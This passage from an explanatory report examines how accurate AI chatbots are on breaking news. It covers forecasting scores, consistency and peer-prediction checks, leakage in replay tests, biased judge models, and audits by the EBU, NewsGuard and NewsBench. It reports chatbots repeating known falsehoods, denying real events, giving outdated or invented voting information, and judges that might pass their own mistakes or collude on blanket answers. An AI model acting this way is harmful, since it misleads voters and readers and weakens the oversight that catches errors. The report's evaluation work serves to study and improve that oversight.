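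| Forecaster | Market questions | Data questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 81.5 | 58.3 | 69.9 |
| BLF, using Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.8 | 62.7 | 73.3 |
| Cassi | 82.0 | 59.6 | 70.8 |
| Grok 4.20 (October only) | 79.5 | 61.4 | 70.5 |
| Foresight-32B (November only) | 81.0 | 57.6 | 69.3 |

These are good forecasts, but much of the skill on market questions comes from the crowd. Every system saw the crowd's forecast, and none did significantly better than repeating it. Only BLF, whose score comes from the replay, clearly beat the baseline overall. None of the three submitted systems did.

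Murphy also tried to improve BLF's calibration with a standard correction that stretches or shrinks probabilities to fit past outcomes. It brought no clear overall gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that those forecasts weren't badly over- or underconfident. But when a simpler version of the system answered the same market question five times, its probabilities typically varied by about nine percentage points, so an overseer should average several runs before taking a figure like 70% literally.

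Good calibration on market questions may not carry over to breaking news. Market questions have exact wording, a closing date and often a crowd's estimate to start from, all of which a rumor about an explosion an hour ago lacks.

### Checks that need no answer key

An overseer can find some errors before the facts are known by asking related questions. If a chatbot gives a 60% chance that a minister has resigned and a 55% chance that she is still in office, the figures add to 115%, so at least one must be wrong. Taking 7.5 points off each improves the combined Brier score by about 0.011 whether or not she has resigned. Similarly, the chance of at least 50 deaths can't exceed the chance of at least 20, and a ceasefire by Friday can't be more likely than one by the end of the month.

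Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed consistency checks of this kind in 2023 for models whose answers people can't verify directly. They found, for example, that GPT-4 sometimes forecast a worse sports record for a later date than for an earlier one, although a record can only improve.

Passing such a consistency check is much weaker evidence than failing it. A chatbot with no record of the raid on Caracas could give the bombing, the capture and the flight to New York a 1% probability each, and those estimates would be consistent but badly wrong.

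*Peer prediction* uses another judge's report in place of the missing answer. Suppose that 10% of startling claims are true and that two judges, Ana and Ben, separately examine the evidence for one of them. Each has an 80% chance of reading it correctly. If Ana concludes that the claim is true, there is only about a 38% chance that Ben will agree, because true claims are rare and Ana may have made a mistake. If she concludes that it is false, there is about a 22% chance that Ben will call it true.

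Rewarding the judges for agreement would fail here. If Ana concluded that the claim is true, she would do better to report "false", because Ben will probably report "false". Peer prediction instead uses Ana's report to forecast Ben's. The overseer enters a 38% chance that Ben will report "true" if Ana reports "true", and a 22% chance if she reports "false". Ana's penalty is the Brier score of that forecast. If she concludes that the claim is true, she expects a penalty of 0.237 for reporting "true" and 0.265 for reporting "false", so she does best to report honestly.

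That holds only if Ben is honest too and the two make their mistakes independently. If both call every claim false, each gets a penalty of about 0.05, while honest judges average about 0.19. Comparing reports across many claims can remove the reward for blanket answers, but it can't expose a mistake that both judges make on the same claims. Two language models trained on similar text, with similar cutoffs, are likely to deny the same recent events, so one model's denial doesn't independently confirm the other's.

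### Replaying the past

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so researchers often test systems on past events. They give a system a question from, say, last October, hide all information from after that date, and score the answer immediately. This works only if none of the later information reaches the system.

Search is one source of leaks. A page dated October may contain a paragraph added in December, and a date filter will let it through. Murphy used four defenses. The search engine filtered by date, a language model screened the results, the data tools excluded anything after the question date, and the software blocked the sites that announce the answers. A second model still found later information in 1.5% of the remaining search results. If a system reads 20 results for a question and the leaks are independent, it has about a 26% chance of seeing at least one.

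It is harder to stop the model from using its own memory. As an earlier section described, telling GPT-5 to assume an earlier date barely changed its accuracy on financial facts. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tested this kind of instruction on questions that the models could answer correctly without it. Told to ignore everything after a certain date, GPT-4o succeeded on 65% of questions that asked directly about later changes, and on only about 50% of questions where a later event mattered but wasn't mentioned. A forecast of 2020 airline traffic, made as if in 2019, would be a question of the second kind, because the model has to ignore a pandemic that the question doesn't mention.

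Asking GPT-4o to think step by step lowered the second figure to 25%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up the later event. The best method for GPT-4o was to have it restate its pretend cutoff and then recall relevant facts from before that date. This raised success to 66%, which still leaves a third of the answers contaminated. Even a success may be superficial, because another of the study's tests required the model to deny that a later event had occurred, and a model that denied everything would have got full marks.

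A model's training data can't include the outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) relies on this when it compares four models with a bookmaker on the tournament's 104 matches. The test stays uncontaminated only for models trained before the matches. When researchers replay a past event as a forecasting test, the safest choice is a model whose training data ends before the event, and they should measure that cutoff rather than rely on the reported one.

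### Judges with a cutoff of their own

Many of the studies in earlier sections used a language model to mark the answers. The judge model also has a knowledge cutoff, so if it marks from memory, it can treat a correct answer about a later event as an invention, much as ChatGPT treated the raid on Caracas. The problem is worst when an old judge marks a new model, because the new model loses points for correct facts that the judge doesn't know. A judge can also accept an outdated answer, as Pęzik and colleagues' marking model could with the one about George Foreman.

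Giving the judge a dated reference answer largely solves this, as long as the answer hasn't expired. The judge then compares two texts instead of recalling the event. But it will probably accept whatever reference it gets, since the models in FutureBench usually accepted even a false passage about an event after their cutoff. A person should check the reference answers, or at least a sample of them.

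An unsettled event has no reference answer. The judge can still decide whether the saved evidence supports a claim, but it should leave the question of truth open. An overseer can test whether it does so by quietly mixing in some recent claims already known to be true or false. These should include true claims that sound unlikely, such as the capture of a sitting president, because a judge that relies on memory will reject them. They should also include plausible false claims, or a judge that accepts everything will pass.

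## How accurate AI systems are on current news

Published error rates for chatbots on current news range from under 1% to 90%, and both figures come from one study. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, found that 0.85% of the factual claims in ChatGPT's answers were false. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes their finding that 90% of four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. To interpret such a rate, a reader needs to know what the testers counted, which questions they asked and how long after the event they asked them.

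### What journalists found in 2025

In March 2025 the Tow Center gave AI search tools excerpts from 200 articles by 20 publishers and asked them to identify the articles. More than 60% of the 1,600 answers were wrong, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*. The test didn't measure whether the tools reported the news correctly, since a chatbot can get a story right and still link to the wrong page. The tools have also changed a great deal since then.

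The largest audit by journalists is the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters put 30 questions from their audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Copilot, Gemini (running 2.5 Flash) and Perplexity. Journalists assessed 2,709 answers in 14 languages and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them, and at least a minor one in 81%.

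The 45% includes answers with significant sourcing or context issues, not just inaccurate ones. Sourcing issues were the most common, with significant ones in 31% of answers, compared with 20% for accuracy and 14% for missing context. Gemini raised the total considerably, because 72% of its answers had a significant sourcing issue and no other assistant exceeded 24%. Without Gemini, the 45% would fall to about 34%. The four assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy issues, at 18–22%.

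The study's design may also have added some sourcing errors. Each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which most users would never do. An assistant that found nothing suitable on the broadcaster's site might cite an old page or attribute someone else's report to the broadcaster. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result because they want AI companies to credit them more clearly and give them more control over their work.

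Many of the accuracy faults were outdated answers. Pope Francis died in April, but in late May ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that he was still pope. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot said a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a 2006 article. When asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini called the idea a misconception and suggested that the user was thinking of a film, although two astronauts had just spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days.

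The results for individual questions are more useful here than the total. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of the answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The earthquake had happened two months earlier, and the assistants had too many reports to draw on, most of them with tolls that later reports had replaced. The Finnish broadcaster Yle observed that assistants often combine articles published at different times. The fictional mayor's four web pages illustrated this error, and the EBU data suggest that it continues long after the event.

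The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so its own answers from the two rounds can be compared. The share with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. The share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance. The comparison may understate the progress, because the BBC used paid versions of three assistants in the first round and free versions in the second.

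Those systems are now well over a year old. According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), the EBU was still citing the October 2025 figures in July 2026. These figures are good evidence of which kinds of question cause trouble, but they don't reliably show how often today's chatbots fail.

### False stories put to chatbots

NewsGuard instead measures how often chatbots repeat stories already known to be false. It picks ten false claims currently spreading. Euronews (2025) reports that it puts each claim to every chatbot using the same three kinds of prompt as in its Pravda test: neutral, leading and malicious. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated the claims in 35% of their answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year before.

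The table also includes results from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) and *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The July and January audits covered 11 chatbots. For the two August audits, the last column is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

| Audit | Repeated the claim | Gave no answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
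| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| January 2026 | over 28% | not published | not published |

NewsGuard ran the audit again in May 2026, but its public summary gives no percentages.

The title of the August 2025 report is accurate, since chatbots repeated nearly twice as many false claims as a year earlier, but it omits that they also debunked more of them. Both figures rose because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer. Among the questions they answered, the false share rose from 26% to 35%, which is a decline in quality but not a doubling. Whether users were better off depends on how much harm a false answer does. Under the scoring rule in the previous section, the 2025 chatbots score higher than the previous year's only if the confidence threshold is below about 45%, which seems too low for news.

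NewsGuard attributes the rise to web search. Chatbots that used to cite a knowledge cutoff now look the subject up, and sometimes find the false story. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) also cites web access and a greater readiness to respond, and adds that both made the chatbots more useful on some questions. The explanation is plausible and fits the EBU's results, where assistants declined only 17 of 3,113 questions. But NewsGuard did not test the same chatbots with search switched off, so its figures can't show how much of the rise came from search.

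The choice of claims probably explains much of the change between audits. Chatbots failed to debunk 40% of the claims in June 2025, counting non-answers as failures, and 25% in July. No developer is likely to have fixed that much in a month. The June total came from 330 answers, but they concerned only ten stories. If failure rates typically vary by 25 points from one story to another, an average over ten stories has a standard error of about 8 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 11. The 17-point rise between the two August audits is only about one and a half times that second figure. The fall in refusals from 31% to none is far too large for the choice of claims to explain.

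Results for a single chatbot are even less reliable. The Decoder reports rates of 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Gemini in August 2025. With ten claims and three prompts for each, that is three and five answers out of 30. Perplexity's change is harder to dismiss, because it had debunked every claim in August 2024 but repeated almost half of them a year later.

NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the malicious prompts by arguing that propagandists use chatbots this way. That is a good reason to test such prompts, but not to combine the results with those for ordinary questions.

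The audit also tests only false claims. A chatbot that answered "That didn't happen" to everything would get a perfect score, even though it would wrongly deny real recent events, as ChatGPT did with the raid on Caracas. NewsGuard could check for this by mixing in true claims, as an overseer can when testing an AI judge. The tests of false stories by NPR and Full Fact (2026), described earlier, also provide little evidence about such denials.

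### From one false claim to a false answer

*NewsBench*, from the AI evaluation company Forum AI, has the newest detailed figures. It covers four models in the versions available on 10 May 2026: Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered 3,135 political questions with web search available and an instruction to say when it was uncertain. About half of the questions came from places such as Reddit and other forums. Experts wrote 750, including some that were deliberately awkward, and the rest were synthetic. Roughly a third of the questions concerned current events.

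Software then split each answer into separate factual claims, and an AI judge marked every claim true or false. An answer passed only if it had no false claims. The pass rate was 91.1% for ChatGPT, 75.4% for Gemini, 58.9% for Claude and 57.1% for Grok, although no model got more than 4.3% of its claims wrong.

Both sets of figures can be right because an answer contains many claims. Take a model that gets 3% of its claims wrong and makes 20 claims in an answer. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, so 46% of its answers contain an error. In general, with an error rate *q* and *n* claims, the chance of at least one false claim is

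1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

The table applies this formula to the four models and compares the result with what Wilde and colleagues found.

| Model | Claims per answer | Claims that were false | Answers with a false claim, by the formula | Answers with a false claim, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.9 | 0.85% | 11% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 3.07% | 30% | 24.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.0 | 3.62% | 50% | 42.9% |
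| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 4.30% | 53% | 41.1% |

The formula overshoots every time, most likely because errors cluster. An answer that puts a vote in the wrong month may get three related claims wrong, which leaves more of the other answers without errors. Answers also differ in length, and the formula uses only the average length.

Whether Claude or Grok ranks as more accurate depends on the measure. Claude got a larger share of its claims wrong, but Grok made more claims per answer and so had slightly more answers with an error. A developer could improve a model's score per answer just by making it say less. For example, at Claude's error rate, an answer with five claims would have only about a 20% chance of containing a false one.

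Neither measure accounts for how much an error matters. If someone asks who won an election, an answer with the right winner but the wrong turnout fails just as one with the wrong winner does. An overseer with limited time should therefore first check the claims the user will act on, then the background details.

Accurate answers didn't necessarily have the best sources. Claude had the highest average score for source quality, 81.5 out of 100, and GPT-5.5 scored 74.3. The score reflects the type of source and whether a state controls it. It doesn't measure whether the source supports the claim, so a user still has to open the links to check, even when they lead to respected institutions.

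### Who decides that a claim is false

The expert-written marking rules for *NewsBench* count a claim as false only if the evidence clearly contradicts it. All other claims count as true, including those that are ambiguous or in legitimate dispute. This is reasonable for settled politics, where it stops a judge from punishing a defensible summary. But it is very lenient for breaking news, because a detail that a model invents, such as a gunman's motive an hour after a shooting, counts as true if nobody can yet refute it. AVeriTeC's annotators could have labelled such a detail "not enough evidence".

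Even with these rules, the experts often disagreed. Wilde and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.39 for whether claims were true, compared with 0.83 for what type of source an answer cited. Most disagreements were about how strictly to read a claim. For example, whether "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem depends on how many governments must have said so and how plainly. A senior expert settled these cases.

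The AI judge was also too ready to reject claims. In a test on about 300 claims, its published scores imply that it rejected roughly a quarter of those the experts had accepted. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 such rejections and found that 60% were correct or at least raised a real problem. For example, one answer said that all restrictions on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained. Including that 60%, Wilde and colleagues consider about 85% of the judge's "false" verdicts defensible.

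The judge marked only 0.85% of GPT-5.5's claims false, so it wrongly rejected at most that share of them, far below the quarter of valid claims it wrongly rejected in the test. The test claims must have been much harder than ordinary ones. If the judge wrongly rejected claims equally often for every model, those errors would explain less than one percentage point of Claude's 4.3%.

The judge ran on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 was also one of the four models under test, where it came first by a wide margin. A judge may accept a mistake that it would have made itself, although this one could search the web, which should reduce the risk. GPT-5.5's lead would be more convincing if it held up in a rerun with a judge from another company.

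### Voting information in 2026

The US midterm elections prompted several tests that were more practical. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a continuing study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good that puts real voters' questions to seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's AI search features. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that in the study's October results, 13.9% of the answers on how, when and where to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

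Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. The other four products averaged about 7%, assuming every product answered the same number of questions. Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, so voters who relied on them could have registered too late.

Anthropic objected that the researchers had accessed Claude partly through the API, where some of its safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that Claude's answers through the API and on the website were similar. Bot Mutiny had not reviewed the full data, so outsiders can't yet settle the point. OpenAI and Google made the same objection to Full Fact's test. The objection is generally fair because a company's consumer app may have different instructions and a different search tool than its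 API.

Officials publish registration deadlines months ahead, and nobody disputes them. A lack of evidence therefore can't explain chatbots' errors about these deadlines, so the errors give a rough idea of how often chatbots fail when the right answer is available but varies by place and year.

Other election tests produced very different rates. The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), a machine-written comparison of news coverage, gives a rate of 5.1% across all of the same nonprofit's voter questions. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) rated 29% of answers to general voting questions in English as incomplete, inaccurate or outdated in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. Of all the answers, 6% were inaccurate and 6% were outdated, so more than half of the 29% were only incomplete.

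Error rates are higher on harder tasks. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, had six chatbots list every race and candidate for addresses in every US county. In 48% of cases, the chatbots failed to give the address's congressional district. ChatGPT added a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. A voter guide contains dozens of claims, so by the formula above, even a small error rate per claim would leave many guides with errors. Schaul and Duncan also traced many of the errors to websites that AI tools seemed to have helped write.

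### Why the error rates differ

The table puts the main results side by side.

| Test | Answers from | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | May–June 2025 | Any significant issue | 45% |
| EBU | May–June 2025 | A significant accuracy issue | 20% |
| NewsGuard | August 2025 | Repeating a known falsehood | 35% |
| Wilde and colleagues | May 2026 | At least one false claim in the answer | 9–43% |
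| Wilde and colleagues | May 2026 | Each false claim | 0.85–4.3% |
| Voting study reported by NPR | October 2026 | A wrong or outdated answer on how to vote | 13.9% |
| Same study | October 2026 | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |

Error rates depend most on what the testers counted. In *NewsBench*, Claude's error rate on the same answers is 4.3% or 41.1%, depending on what is counted. In the voting study, counting only harmful errors cuts the rate by more than half.

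Error rates also depend on the choice and format of questions. NewsGuard selects stories because they are false and spreading, so its 35% rate applies to questions about such stories, not to news in general. In *NewsBench*, nearly 36% of answers about elections had a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government, compared with an average of about 29% for the four models across all topics. The chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested on same-day BBC stories got only 3–11% of answers wrong with search, but they chose from five options and made one claim at a time.

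Differences between the products tested explain some of the remaining difference in results. The EBU used free apps, Wilde and colleagues used recent models through the API at high reasoning settings, and the two tests were a year apart. Some of the fall from the EBU's 45% to GPT-5.5's 8.9% is probably progress, but the EBU counted poor sourcing and missing context as well as errors of fact, and its journalists worked in 14 languages. None of these tests put the same questions to both older and newer models under the same rules, so the BBC's two rounds are still the best evidence of improvement over time, and they end in June 2025.

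These studies support at most a range of accuracy, not a single number. A current chatbot with search usually answers a simple, settled question about the news correctly. A long answer about politics has a chance of between about 9% and 40% of containing a false claim, depending on the model.

### What users come to believe

Errors do more harm if readers trust the answers and if more people read them. The EBU cites BBC research in which just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarize information accurately. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, as quoted by Advanced Television, found that 10% of people use chatbots for news, up from about 7% a year before.

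A high error rate doesn't by itself mean that users end up misinformed. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) describe randomized trials with 2,858 people in Britain. Some participants researched political issues with a chatbot and others searched the internet. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount.

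This is compatible with the audits. If 96 claims in 100 are true, a reader who knew little beforehand will learn more than they get wrong. People who skim search results instead also make mistakes. But the trials covered political issues that already had plenty of reliable material. They don't show what happens when someone asks about an explosion an hour ago and the chatbot's answer repeats a rumor or denies that it happened.

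### The missing measurement

None of these audits tracks accuracy hour by hour as an event unfolds. NewsGuard's comes closest because it tests claims in the month they are spreading. NewsGuard warns that repeating its audit weeks later will probably give different results, since chatbots start to cite debunks once they appear. If answers can change within weeks, accuracy in the first few hours of an event may well differ from the audit results too.

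An average error rate can hide how often a chatbot is wrong in the first hours after an event. For example, a chatbot might get half its answers about an event wrong in the first six hours and 5% wrong for the rest of the month. A tester who asked at evenly spaced times would report an error rate of 5.4%. But people ask about news when it breaks. If half of their questions came in the first six hours, they would get a wrong answer 27.5% of the time.

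To measure this, testers would have to ask each chatbot the same questions at fixed intervals, starting with the first report, and save the answers along with the pages available at the time. They would need to include real events as well as hoaxes, so that a chatbot that denied a real event would be marked wrong. They would also have to judge separately whether each answer was justified at that hour and whether it proved true. The reply "Nobody has confirmed who was responsible" would then get credit at four in the morning but not at noon, after the official announcement.
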